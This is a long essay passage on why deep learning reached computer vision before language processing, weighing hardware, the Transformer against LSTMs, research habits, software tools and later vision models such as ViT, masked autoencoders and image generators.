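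The difference in practice was much smaller than 512 to 1. By Clark and colleagues' figures, ELMo's LSTMs performed about 8 × 10¹⁶ operations per card per day and GPT's Transformer about 2 × 10¹⁷, or 2.5 times as many. GPT's cards were also nominally about 40% faster, and adjusting for that leaves a factor of about two. Clark and colleagues warn that such training times are hard to compare because some of the code was poorly optimised. Recurrent networks used parallel hardware inefficiently, but Google still trained the LSTMs in its translation system on 96 graphics cards.

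### Whether the Transformer was necessary

ELMo and ULMFiT both used LSTMs, so pretraining did not require the Transformer. Parallel architectures for text also existed before the Transformer. ConvS2S, a convolutional translation network from 2017, scored 40.5 BLEU from English to French, slightly above a single network from Google's translation system, using about as much computation.

The Transformer, however, used computation more efficiently. Its larger version scored 41.8 on the same test with 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, about a sixth of what Google's single network had used. The true number may be lower still, since Epoch AI counted the operations directly and got only 7 × 10¹⁸. In English-to-German translation, a smaller Transformer beat every earlier system after 12 hours of training on eight graphics cards.

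To test how much the architecture mattered for pretraining, Radford and colleagues replaced GPT's Transformer with an LSTM, and the average score across their tasks fell by 5.6 points. The Transformer had an advantage in this comparison because it had 12 layers and the LSTM had one, but the drop was larger than GPT's lead over a standard network with ELMo.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020) compared how LSTMs and Transformers improve with size. LSTMs predicted words near the beginning of a passage about as well as Transformers did, but their predictions stopped improving after fewer than 100 tokens, while Transformers continued to benefit from the extra context. This matters more for question answering, where the answer may be several sentences away, than for judging a short review.

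The size of the advantage also seems to depend on the amount of computation. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Most of the innovations they tested brought small gains that changed little with scale, but the benefit of switching from LSTMs to Transformers grew as training runs got larger. That switch accounted for most of the progress they could explain. The total they could explain depends partly on extrapolating from small experiments to much larger models.

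If that pattern holds at the scale of 2018, it fits the history well. LSTMs were good enough for ULMFiT and ELMo, which needed little computation, while a model that needed as much as BERT had more to gain from a Transformer. It also means that if the Transformer had existed in 2015, a researcher comparing it with an LSTM on little computing power might not have seen much difference.

Recent recurrent networks suggest that the main obstacle was the design of the LSTM, not recurrence itself. Feng, Tung and colleagues (2024), in *Were RNNs All We Needed?*, simplified the LSTM so that the weights controlling its memory depend only on the current word. Each update then has the form

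hₜ = aₜ · hₜ₋₁ + bₜ

where hₜ is the memory after word t, and aₜ and bₜ come from that word alone. The network can therefore compute every a and b at the same time. It can also merge two updates into one without knowing the starting memory, because

h₂ = a₂a₁ · h₀ + (a₂b₁ + b₂)

has the same form as a single update. Merging neighbouring pairs, then pairs of pairs, takes nine rounds for 512 words instead of 512 steps. On texts of that length, a training step for the simplified networks was over 100 times faster than for the traditional versions.

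Beck, Pöppel and colleagues (2024) made a related change in *xLSTM* and trained networks with up to 1.3 billion weights, which predicted text at least as well as Transformers of similar size. Recurrent networks also have an advantage with long texts, because their memory stays the same size and their computation grows in proportion to the length of the text, while the computation for attention grows with the square of the length (*Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, 2025).

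These networks rely heavily on what researchers learned after 2018, so they do not prove that someone could have built them in 2014. But their algebra is simple and did not require newer hardware.

### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, called this kind of dependence the "hardware lottery" in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). An idea wins the lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Hooker's main example is deep learning. Researchers had worked out backpropagation and convolutional networks by the end of the 1980s, but ran them on ordinary processors, which were badly suited to the task, until they began using graphics cards.

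Hooker's idea helps explain why deep learning transformed vision first. A convolutional network can process every position in a photograph at once, so AlexNet could use its graphics cards well. The LSTM was less suited to such cards. Language researchers did not have a network that fit the hardware well until Vaswani and colleagues designed the transformer in 2017. GPT and BERT followed the next year.

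Still, luck with hardware explains only part of the Transformer's success. It produced better translations with fewer operations and made better use of long passages, which would be advantages on any machine. The need for more computing power and a parallel architecture also leaves much of the delay unexplained, because ULMFiT needed neither a Transformer nor more computation than AlexNet, yet it came out only five months before GPT.

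## Explanation: research habits and software slowed adoption

The hardware of 2013 could have trained a model like ULMFiT in about a week, so hardware may have had little to do with why language researchers adopted pretraining late. They may have seen little need for a general network because they valued linguistic structure and designed a separate system for each task. They may also have lacked shared software for deep networks, which would have made experiments slow and laborious.

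### A separate design for each task

*Paradigm Shift in Natural Language Processing* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2021) sorts language systems into seven frameworks, each with its own form of input and output. Researchers usually needed three of these just to recognise names. One kind of system labelled each word in turn to find ordinary names. Another classified whole stretches of words to find names inside other names, such as "Toronto" in "University of Toronto". A third built up its answer through a series of actions to find names interrupted by other words.

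This variety made it awkward to reuse a whole pretrained network. Word vectors could go into the first layer of any system, but the layers above had to suit the task. An entailment system, for example, usually had a special component for comparing the two sentences. With BERT, researchers could join the sentences into one text and have the network classify it. Sun and colleagues describe more and more tasks switching frameworks after pretrained models appeared, so pretraining at least partly caused the designs to merge.

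Some researchers had tried to do without special designs much earlier. Ronan Collobert and Jason Weston published an early version of the idea in 2008, and Collobert and colleagues wanted their 2011 networks to avoid "task-specific engineering". The 2008 paper won an award in 2018 for its lasting influence. Facebook (2018), which by then employed both researchers, wrote that the paper's ideas took several years to become mainstream because they were so different from other language research at the time. Ruder (2018) also noted that two of these ideas, pretrained word vectors and convolutional networks for text, had become widespread only recently.

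### Doubts about the Transformer

Many language researchers were also unimpressed by the Transformer in 2017, according to an oral history by Quanta Magazine (2025), which interviewed 19 people from the field. Ellie Pavlick of Brown University remembered a Google workshop where Jakob Uszkoreit, one of the Transformer's designers, stressed how little the design drew on any insight about language. She said the audience's main reaction was "This is all just hacks." Thomas McCoy, now at Yale, recalled a research team dismissing Transformers as "a flash in the pan".

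Ray Mooney of the University of Texas thought, and still thinks, that the Transformer was conceptually the wrong model for language. But Nazneen Rajani, then one of his doctoral students, remembered that students in the same reading group saw it as a turning point.

These doubts cannot explain much of the delay, because GPT came out only about a year after the Transformer. By 2017 most of the field had also accepted neural networks, but the sceptics objected to one designed with almost no regard for linguistics.

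The interviewees also knew by then that deep learning had succeeded, and a dismissal that turned out badly wrong is easier to remember than one that turned out right. Statements from the time are better evidence of researchers' attitudes. Manning expected modest gains in his 2015 essay. In *Response to Goldberg's Blog on Deep Learning for NLG*, Reiter (2017) complained of "major problems" in deep learning papers on text generation, including papers from top venues. Reiter was criticising the quality of the research, though, and a researcher could agree with him and still expect the method to succeed.

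### Vision researchers were sceptical too

In the prologue to the 2017 reprint of their AlexNet paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues write that the leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by Yann LeCun around the time they were building the network. The stated reason was that the paper used neural networks and therefore gave no insight into how to design a vision system. They add that most vision researchers believed people had to design such a system by hand, using a detailed understanding of the task. The Transformer drew a very similar complaint five years later.

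The Toronto group was on the winning side of this argument, so its account needs outside support. *La revanche des neurones* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018), a history of neural networks, draws on interviews with three French computer scientists. One, a vision researcher, said that neural network papers were impossible to publish until 2010 and that the same conference had turned LeCun down. When LeCun visited the researcher's laboratory, nobody wanted to go to lunch with him.

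The same researcher gave a better reason than fashion for the rejections. LeCun's ten-layer network did about as well as other methods, so reviewers asked what was new about it. LeCun replied that there was not enough data. In 2011, Collobert and colleagues' language networks also roughly matched engineered systems. Some of the apparent prejudice in both fields was a reasonable response to unremarkable results.

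Many machine learning researchers also objected to neural networks on theoretical grounds. They preferred support vector machines, classifiers whose training problem is convex. In a convex problem, the error plotted against the weights forms a single bowl, so moving downhill always leads to the lowest point. A neural network's error has many dips, and training might end in a poor one. In 2007, after the main machine learning conference rejected their papers, LeCun and his allies held their own session and bused participants to it. In his talk there, LeCun asked who was afraid of non-convex functions.

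Pascal Fua, a vision researcher at EPFL in Lausanne, told the conference newsletter CVPR Daily (2020) that as a doctoral student he was warned that neural networks did not work. He avoided them and still knew very little about them in 2012. Jitendra Malik, another prominent vision researcher, was also sceptical before AlexNet, and told Hinton that convincing the field would take results on the real-world datasets that vision researchers used.

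If anything, vision researchers resisted neural networks for longer. LeCun trained a convolutional network to read handwritten postcodes in 1989, 23 years before AlexNet. Only five years separate Collobert and Weston's 2008 paper from word2vec, which made pretrained word vectors routine. The comparison is rough, since no computer in 1989 could have trained AlexNet, but it doesn't suggest that language researchers were more resistant. Resistance can therefore explain why deep learning transformed vision first only if something ended that resistance earlier in vision.

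### How quickly each field changed its mind

AlexNet gave Malik and other sceptics the kind of result they had asked for. The vision researcher whom Cardon and colleagues interviewed described a packed room at the October 2012 workshop and said that senior figures were stunned because AlexNet had made ten years of careful tuning worthless. R-CNN and similar work resolved the sceptics' doubts about other tasks within a year or two.

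In this 2018 interview, the researcher remembered the gist correctly, including the ten-point lead, but got some figures wrong. The best rival's error was 26.2%, not 27.03%, and AlexNet had 60 million weights, not 100 million. Recollections like this are better evidence of how an event felt than of why it happened when it did.

Language processing had no comparable shock before 2018, because the success of neural networks in translation didn't force researchers on other tasks to change how they worked. BERT was much harder to ignore. Julian Michael, then a doctoral student at the University of Washington, told Quanta Magazine that many projects were "dropped on the floor" when it came out. Anna Rogers, then a junior researcher, remembered her group concluding that they would have to work on BERT because everyone else was.

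Counts of published papers support these memories. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LMs* (Zhu and Rzeszotarski, 2024) searched for model names in 750 papers from a major language conference held in late 2020. BERT made up 41% of all mentions, or 55% with the models derived from it, compared with 20% for recurrent networks and 6% for convolutional ones. Papers can mention a model without using it, but this is still a remarkable concentration two years after BERT's release.

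The researchers whom Gururaja and colleagues interviewed saw this as part of a recurring cycle. After a key paper, many others apply its method to every available task. One interviewee called this "land grab stuff", and another called it picking low-hanging fruit. The work has low status but is likely to succeed and attract citations. Once the easy gains run out, researchers examine the method's flaws and try new designs, until one of these designs starts the next cycle. The comparison between the papers that followed BERT and those that followed AlexNet came up in discussion of this cycle.

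Language researchers therefore copied a large success about as fast as vision researchers did, which counts against the idea that their habits slowed adoption. Those habits could still have slowed the search for such a success. One interviewee said that anyone who tried to break with the current approach would get bad reviews. But most of the interviewees who criticised peer review had other complaints, and vision researchers faced the same incentives before 2012.

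### Which tools came first

Gururaja and colleagues suggest that researchers favour the methods their tools make easy, a software counterpart to Sara Hooker's "hardware lottery". Their interviewees recalled using their own group's code or starting from scratch for each project, and one estimated that reimplementing other people's papers took 90% of the time. Machine translation was an exception because it had a shared toolkit, Moses, from 2007. As shared tools later spread, the time a new student needed to get started fell from six months to a few weeks.

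The table shows when the main tools and trained networks became available.

| Date | Release | Field | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | The Toronto group's graphics-card code | Vision | Part of the AlexNet work |
| 2013 | word2vec's code and word vectors | Language | Five years before BERT |
| 2013–2014 | Caffe, a toolkit from the Berkeley group behind DeCAF | Vision | One to two years after AlexNet |
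| 2014 | Caffe's Model Zoo, a collection of trained networks | Vision | Two years after AlexNet |
| November 2015 | TensorFlow, Google's general toolkit | Both | Two years before ULMFiT |
| January 2017 | PyTorch, Facebook's general toolkit | Both | One year before ULMFiT |
| 2017 | DyNet and AllenNLP, toolkits for language | Language | Up to a year before ELMo |
| Late 2018 | BERT's code and weights | Language | Within weeks of the paper |
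| November 2018 | Hugging Face's PyTorch version of BERT | Language | One month after the paper |

AlexNet won the vision contest before vision researchers had convenient software for deep learning. The vision researcher in *La revanche des neurones* recalled that only about five laboratories in the world could get deep networks to work. Caffe and its Model Zoo helped other groups follow AlexNet, but they came too late to explain its success.

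In language, unlike in vision, general tools came before the breakthrough. TensorFlow had been available for two years when ULMFiT appeared, so a lack of such tools is a poor explanation for the last part of the delay. It didn't stop experts earlier either. Sutskever and colleagues built their translation network in 2014, and Dai and Le pretrained a whole LSTM in 2015, both before TensorFlow's public release. Better software might still have encouraged more people to try. Four of the seven ELMo researchers also worked on AllenNLP, and ULMFiT and ELMo both came out within about a year of PyTorch. This timing suggests that software helped, but faster hardware and better training methods arrived in the same years.

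Hugging Face's software came after BERT and helped to spread it. The researchers whom Gururaja and colleagues interviewed talked about software most when discussing this period. One said that people had previously shared libraries, but now everyone used "the same base models". Gururaja and colleagues also counted how often papers name each library and found the field concentrating on fewer tools over time. The counts confirm that the change happened, but they don't show that a lack of tools caused the earlier delay.

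The interviews are also limited as evidence about causes. Gururaja and colleagues held them between November 2022 and May 2023, at least four years after BERT and in the months around ChatGPT's release. Nearly all the interviewees worked in the United States, and all had published repeatedly in the field. People who had left language research, perhaps because others had no interest in their work on neural networks in 2010, were not in the sample.

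### Knowing how to reuse a network

Pretrained word vectors were so popular that 21% of the 2019 papers in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of language research, cited GloVe. But according to Howard and Ruder, researchers did not know how to fine-tune a whole network.

The ULMFiT paper's own results give this some support. Fine-tuning every layer in the ordinary way achieved 62% to 85% of the full method's improvement over training from random weights, depending on the dataset, so a researcher who tried this obvious approach could have seen a substantial gain. But the simplest method from computer vision, training only the last layer, often did worse than training from random weights. Someone who tried it first might reasonably have concluded that pretraining did not work for text.

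## What the years after 2018 show about the explanations

After BERT, language processing advanced first and computer vision borrowed from it. Vision researchers adopted a nearly unmodified Transformer in 2020, three years after its first use in translation. In 2021, three years after BERT, they got its training method, which hides part of the input, to work well on images. By then the largest language models had over 100 billion weights, while most vision networks still learned from labelled photographs.

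This reversal shows that any advantage vision had in 2012 and kept after 2018 was not enough to keep it ahead. One example is a clear benchmark. Volkov and colleagues write that ImageNet accuracy is still the most commonly reported score in visual recognition. But language researchers were the first to make pretraining without labels work on a large scale.

The test is limited because what held vision back after 2018 need not be what held language back before then. Vision researchers already had reusable networks in 2018, so they had less reason to look for a way to train without labels than language researchers, who had no such networks in 2015.

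### How the Vision Transformer reads a picture

Cost was one obstacle to using Transformers on images. Attention compares every item with every other, and a picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels, which makes about 2.5 billion pairs. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, avoided this by treating small squares of the picture as if they were words:

1. Cut the picture into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. This gives 14 rows of 14, or 196 patches.

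2. List the colour values in each patch (16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers) and multiply them by learned weights to get a vector, the counterpart of a word vector.

3. Add a learned vector for the patch's position, because attention takes no account of order.

4. Feed the vectors into an ordinary Transformer, along with one extra vector whose output serves to predict the category.

With 196 patches there are only 38,416 pairs to compare. The Vision Transformer, or ViT, came from a group that included Jakob Uszkoreit, one of the Transformer's designers. They copied the dimensions of its two smaller versions directly from BERT.

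Unlike BERT, which learned from unlabelled text, ViT was pretrained on labelled photographs for its main results. The table shows how often its first guess was right on ImageNet after pretraining on each of three sets of these photographs.

| Pretraining data | Images | ViT, 86 million weights | ViT, 307 million weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet contest set | 1.3 million | 77.9% | 76.5% |
| Full ImageNet | 14 million | 84.0% | 85.2% |
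| JFT-300M (Google's private collection) | 303 million | 84.2% | 87.1% |

When trained only on the contest set, ViT was a few points less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size, and the bigger ViT did worse than the smaller one. When pretrained on JFT-300M, the bigger ViT overtook the convolutional networks. In its best configuration it scored 87.8%, compared with 87.5% for a very large convolutional network pretrained on the same photographs, and used about a fifteenth of the computing time. In a more controlled comparison, ViT used a quarter to half as much computing time as convolutional networks.

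Dosovitskiy and colleagues also looked for the crossover by training on random subsets of JFT-300M. A small ViT did much worse than a convolutional network of similar speed when both were trained on 9 million images, but better with 90 million.

The explanation is that a convolutional network has built-in assumptions that neighbouring pixels belong together and that a feature is the same wherever it appears, while ViT has very little of this built in. At the start of training, ViT's position vectors contain no information about which patches are next to each other, so it has to learn this from examples. It does learn this, and after training, patches in the same row or column have similar position vectors. Built-in assumptions therefore substitute for data, and become less valuable as the amount of data grows.

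The ViT results help explain why AlexNet succeeded with 1.2 million photographs. Its convolutional design supplied knowledge about images that a more general network would have needed many more photographs to learn. Language researchers had no design as helpful, since recurrent networks process words in order but have no built-in knowledge of grammar, so they probably needed more examples than SNLI or SQuAD could provide. The ViT results therefore strengthen the labelled-data explanation, though the amount of data a field needs depends on its networks.

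The Vision Transformer (ViT) results weaken the idea that the Transformer helped language mainly because it works in parallel. Convolutional networks were already parallel, yet ViT needed less computation than they did to reach the same accuracy.

### Why hiding words worked before hiding patches

Dosovitskiy and colleagues also tried BERT's training task on ViT, which, like BERT, is a transformer. They hid half the patches in each image and trained the model to predict the average colour of each hidden patch. After fine-tuning, it scored 79.9% on ImageNet, two points better than training from scratch but four points worse than pretraining with labels.

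He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, found a version that beat labelled pretraining. They also asked why the approach had worked in language first, since vision researchers had tried hiding parts of images before BERT. They give three reasons:

1. Vision relied on convolutional networks, which work on a regular grid and have no natural place for a marker meaning "this part is missing". ViT removed that obstacle.

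2. Images are much more redundant than text. If one patch of a dog's back is missing, a network can fill it in by continuing the surrounding fur, without recognising a dog. Filling in a missing word usually takes some understanding of the sentence.

3. A network that predicts pixels, unlike one that predicts words, has to spend some of its layers on fine detail that is of little use for recognising objects.

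Their masked autoencoder deals with redundancy by hiding 75% of the patches, compared with BERT's 15% of tokens. Of 196 patches, it removes 147 at random and passes the other 49 to a large network called the encoder. A much smaller network, the decoder, takes the encoder's output together with markers for the gaps, and predicts the missing pixels. Training reduces the average squared error

L = (1/m) Σᵢ (x̂ᵢ − xᵢ)²

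where xᵢ is a hidden colour value, x̂ᵢ is the prediction for it, and m is the number of hidden values, here 147 × 768 = 112,896. After pretraining, researchers discard the decoder and fine-tune the encoder on complete pictures.

This design also avoids BERT's mismatch between training and use, because the encoder never receives a blank. When He and colleagues gave the encoder blanks, training took almost three times as long, and accuracy with a frozen encoder fell from 73.5% to 59.6%.

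The largest network reached 87.8% accuracy on ImageNet after pretraining on the contest photographs without their labels and then fine-tuning with the labels. This was a record for methods using only those photographs. The features were also more general than those learned with labels. In object detection on COCO, a ViT scored 53.3 after pretraining without labels, compared with 49.3 after pretraining on the same photographs with labels.

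The evidence for redundancy as the main obstacle is mixed. With a frozen encoder, accuracy rose from 54.6% to 73.5% as the share of hidden patches increased to 75%, which fits the argument. But with fine-tuning, hiding anywhere from 40% to 80% of patches worked well, and every share the group tried beat training from scratch. Hiding too few patches was therefore a problem mainly for researchers who wanted to use the features without further training.

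*DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) offers a related reason. Text consists of separate units, which makes it easy to turn into a prediction task, while an image is a continuous signal. Kaiming He and colleagues had in effect tested part of this by training a network to predict one of a fixed set of codes for each patch, as if patches were words. It scored 85.3%, compared with 85.4% for a network that predicted pixels after each patch's brightness and contrast had been evened out. Separate units may have made the prediction task easier to think of, but they were not necessary for it to work on images.

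The redundancy argument can explain why vision fell behind, but it makes language's late start more puzzling. It gives a reason for language to lead in learning without labels, and that reason already applied in 2012, when text was no more redundant than in 2018.

The masked autoencoder strengthens a different explanation, that researchers lacked a working method. The contest photographs had been available for years before anyone learned more from them without labels than with them, and the text used in 2018 had also been available for years. Computing power mattered too, since pretraining a 24-layer ViT took 31 hours on 128 TPU cores.

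### Captions and unlabelled images

Another way to avoid category labels is to train on the captions that people write for pictures online. OpenAI's CLIP, from 2021, trains two networks together, one for images and one for text. Each produces a vector, and training moves a picture's vector towards the vector of its own caption and away from those of other captions. Researchers had trained networks to predict the words in captions as early as 2016, but according to Siméoni and colleagues, learning from captions reached its full potential only with this kind of matching.

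A caption can mention anything, including colours, actions and brand names, while an ImageNet label names one of 1,000 categories. CLIP's success shows that researchers did not need ImageNet's kind of label once they had enough captioned pictures, but it does not show whether vision models needed language at all.

*Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training two families of networks on the same 2 billion web images. One family used CLIP's method, which learns from images and their captions, and the other used only the images. The researchers then froze each network, connected it to a language model, and tested the pair on 16 sets of questions about pictures. The CLIP networks did better at small sizes but largely stopped improving beyond 3 billion weights. The image-only networks kept improving and had a higher average score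 from 5 billion weights.

Text still had some part in this result, because the pictures came from a collection filtered using captions and a language model gave the answers. But the experiment shows that a large enough vision network can learn as much from pictures alone as from pictures with captions.

Image-only training also needs varied pictures. When Fan and colleagues trained networks this way on just the ImageNet contest set, raising their size from 1 to 3 billion weights did not improve them. Networks trained on 2 billion images did improve with size, but only modestly on traditional tests such as ImageNet accuracy, and much more clearly on questions about pictures. Vision's favourite benchmark, ImageNet, therefore understated the method's promise, which is further reason to doubt that a clear benchmark always speeds up a field.

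The DINOv3 network was trained without labels at a similar scale, with 6.7 billion weights, about 20 times as many as the larger BERT. It learns partly by producing similar outputs for different crops of the same picture, and partly by predicting its own description of hidden patches. With its weights frozen, it outperformed specialised, fine-tuned systems at detecting objects and at labelling every pixel of a scene.

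Siméoni and colleagues started with about 17 billion public Instagram images and used automatic methods to select a balanced set of 1.7 billion. They added ImageNet and pictures similar to those in existing datasets. In shorter test runs, a network trained on this mixture scored 87.0 on a benchmark of plant and animal species, compared with 70.1 for one trained on the unsorted images. Some of the gain probably came from choosing pictures that resembled the benchmarks.

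One training batch in ten contained only photographs from the ImageNet contest, without their labels. Besides labelling the photographs, ImageNet's builders had chosen a wide range of subjects and found clear pictures of them. This fits Ruder's condition that a dataset should represent the problems of its field. It also suggests that the labelled-data explanation slightly overstates the importance of the labels.

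Both projects support the explanation based on computing power for vision after 2018. They provide little evidence that a lack of computing power held back language processing before then, because ULMFiT needed so little computation.

### Video and image generators as general models

By 2020, users could give a language model a new task by describing it in words, but vision had no equivalent. *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares machine vision in 2025 to language processing a few years earlier, when it too had excellent separate models for separate tasks. The paper argues that video generators will replace most of the vision models.

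The Google DeepMind group gave Google's video generator Veo 3 a starting picture and a written instruction. For mazes, for example, they asked for a video of a red circle sliding along the white path to a green one. They generated 18,384 videos covering 62 tasks they judged by eye and seven they measured. Veo 3 solved 78% of mazes on a 5-by-5 grid within ten attempts, compared with 14% for Veo 2, which Google had announced about five months earlier.

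Veo 3 was still behind specialised models. The best of its ten attempts at finding edges scored 0.77, while the best specialised system scored 0.90. Veo 3's score overstates what a user would get, because a user would not know which attempt to pick. *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?*, a 2025 study of Veo 3, found that it often failed when the target was small, partly hidden or surrounded by clutter.

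The following April, Gabeur, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners*, reported stronger results with Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro. They mixed a small amount of data from vision tasks into its training to teach it to answer with pictures. When asked to mark a skateboard in pure yellow, the resulting model, Vision Banana, produces an image in which a simple program can find the yellow pixels. The table compares Vision Banana with the best systems listed in the paper, and higher scores are better.

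| Task | Vision Banana | Best rival not trained on the benchmark's data | Best system trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling each pixel of a street scene | 69.9 | 65.2 | 84.2 |
| Outlining every object of a given kind | 47.5 | 24.6 | 61.2 |
| Outlining an object described in words | 73.8 | 73.4 | 83.8 |

Gabeur and colleagues conclude that learning to generate images can serve the same role in vision as pretraining on text does in language. The results in the middle column support this, but systems trained on each benchmark's own data still score 10 to 14 points higher than Vision Banana. BERT had beaten such systems across GLUE, though the comparison is a little unfair to Vision Banana because BERT also trained on each task's own examples.

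Later studies in 2026 suggest the same, with similar reservations. *Video Generation Models are General-Purpose Vision Learners* describes a model built on a video generator that matched or beat leading specialised models on a range of tasks. To estimate distances in a scene, it needed 7 to 500 times less training data than some of them. *Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?* found that specialised models were still more accurate and efficient on familiar kinds of picture, while generators were more competitive on unfamiliar ones. *Open Vision Banana* then released every component of such a model, which should help other groups reuse the method, as BERT's release did in language.

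These results weaken the claim that a field needs its own ImageNet, one large dataset labelled for a central task. Generators learn from pictures and videos with descriptions, and a little extra training makes them useful for tasks no one had in mind when collecting the data.

### Was text the easier material?

In *Language Models in Plato's Cave* (2025), the machine learning researcher Sergey Levine proposes a reason why predicting video has not achieved what predicting words has. He argues that text is a product of human thinking, so a language model can copy some of people's mental representations without discovering how people acquired them. A video model, in his view, must instead learn how the world behaves from raw footage.

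Yann LeCun's experience fits this. In an interview (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he recalls focusing on video because he believed "if we can do video, we can do everything", but learning from it without labels turned out to be "much harder than from text".

Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) also found some experimental support in *Beyond Language Modeling*. They trained Transformers on text and images together, keeping the total computation fixed and varying how they split it between a larger model and more data. The best split for images used considerably more data than the best split for text. The images first passed through a separate, already trained network, so this result may not hold for learning from raw pixels.

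If text is easier to learn from, it is unsurprising that language processing led after 2018, but harder to explain its late start by the nature of text, since books and Wikipedia contained the same human knowledge in 2012. Levine's and LeCun's observations therefore count against the first explanation, that words left deep networks little to discover, and in favour of the explanations based on method, architecture and computing power.

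Levine makes his argument about language models, but it can also be extended to vision's early lead. AlexNet, too, learned from a product of human thinking, because ImageNet's labels recorded people's decisions about what each picture showed. In 2012, vision researchers had a large supply of human judgements in a form their networks could learn from. Language researchers had a far larger supply in ordinary text, but did not yet have a reliable way to use it.
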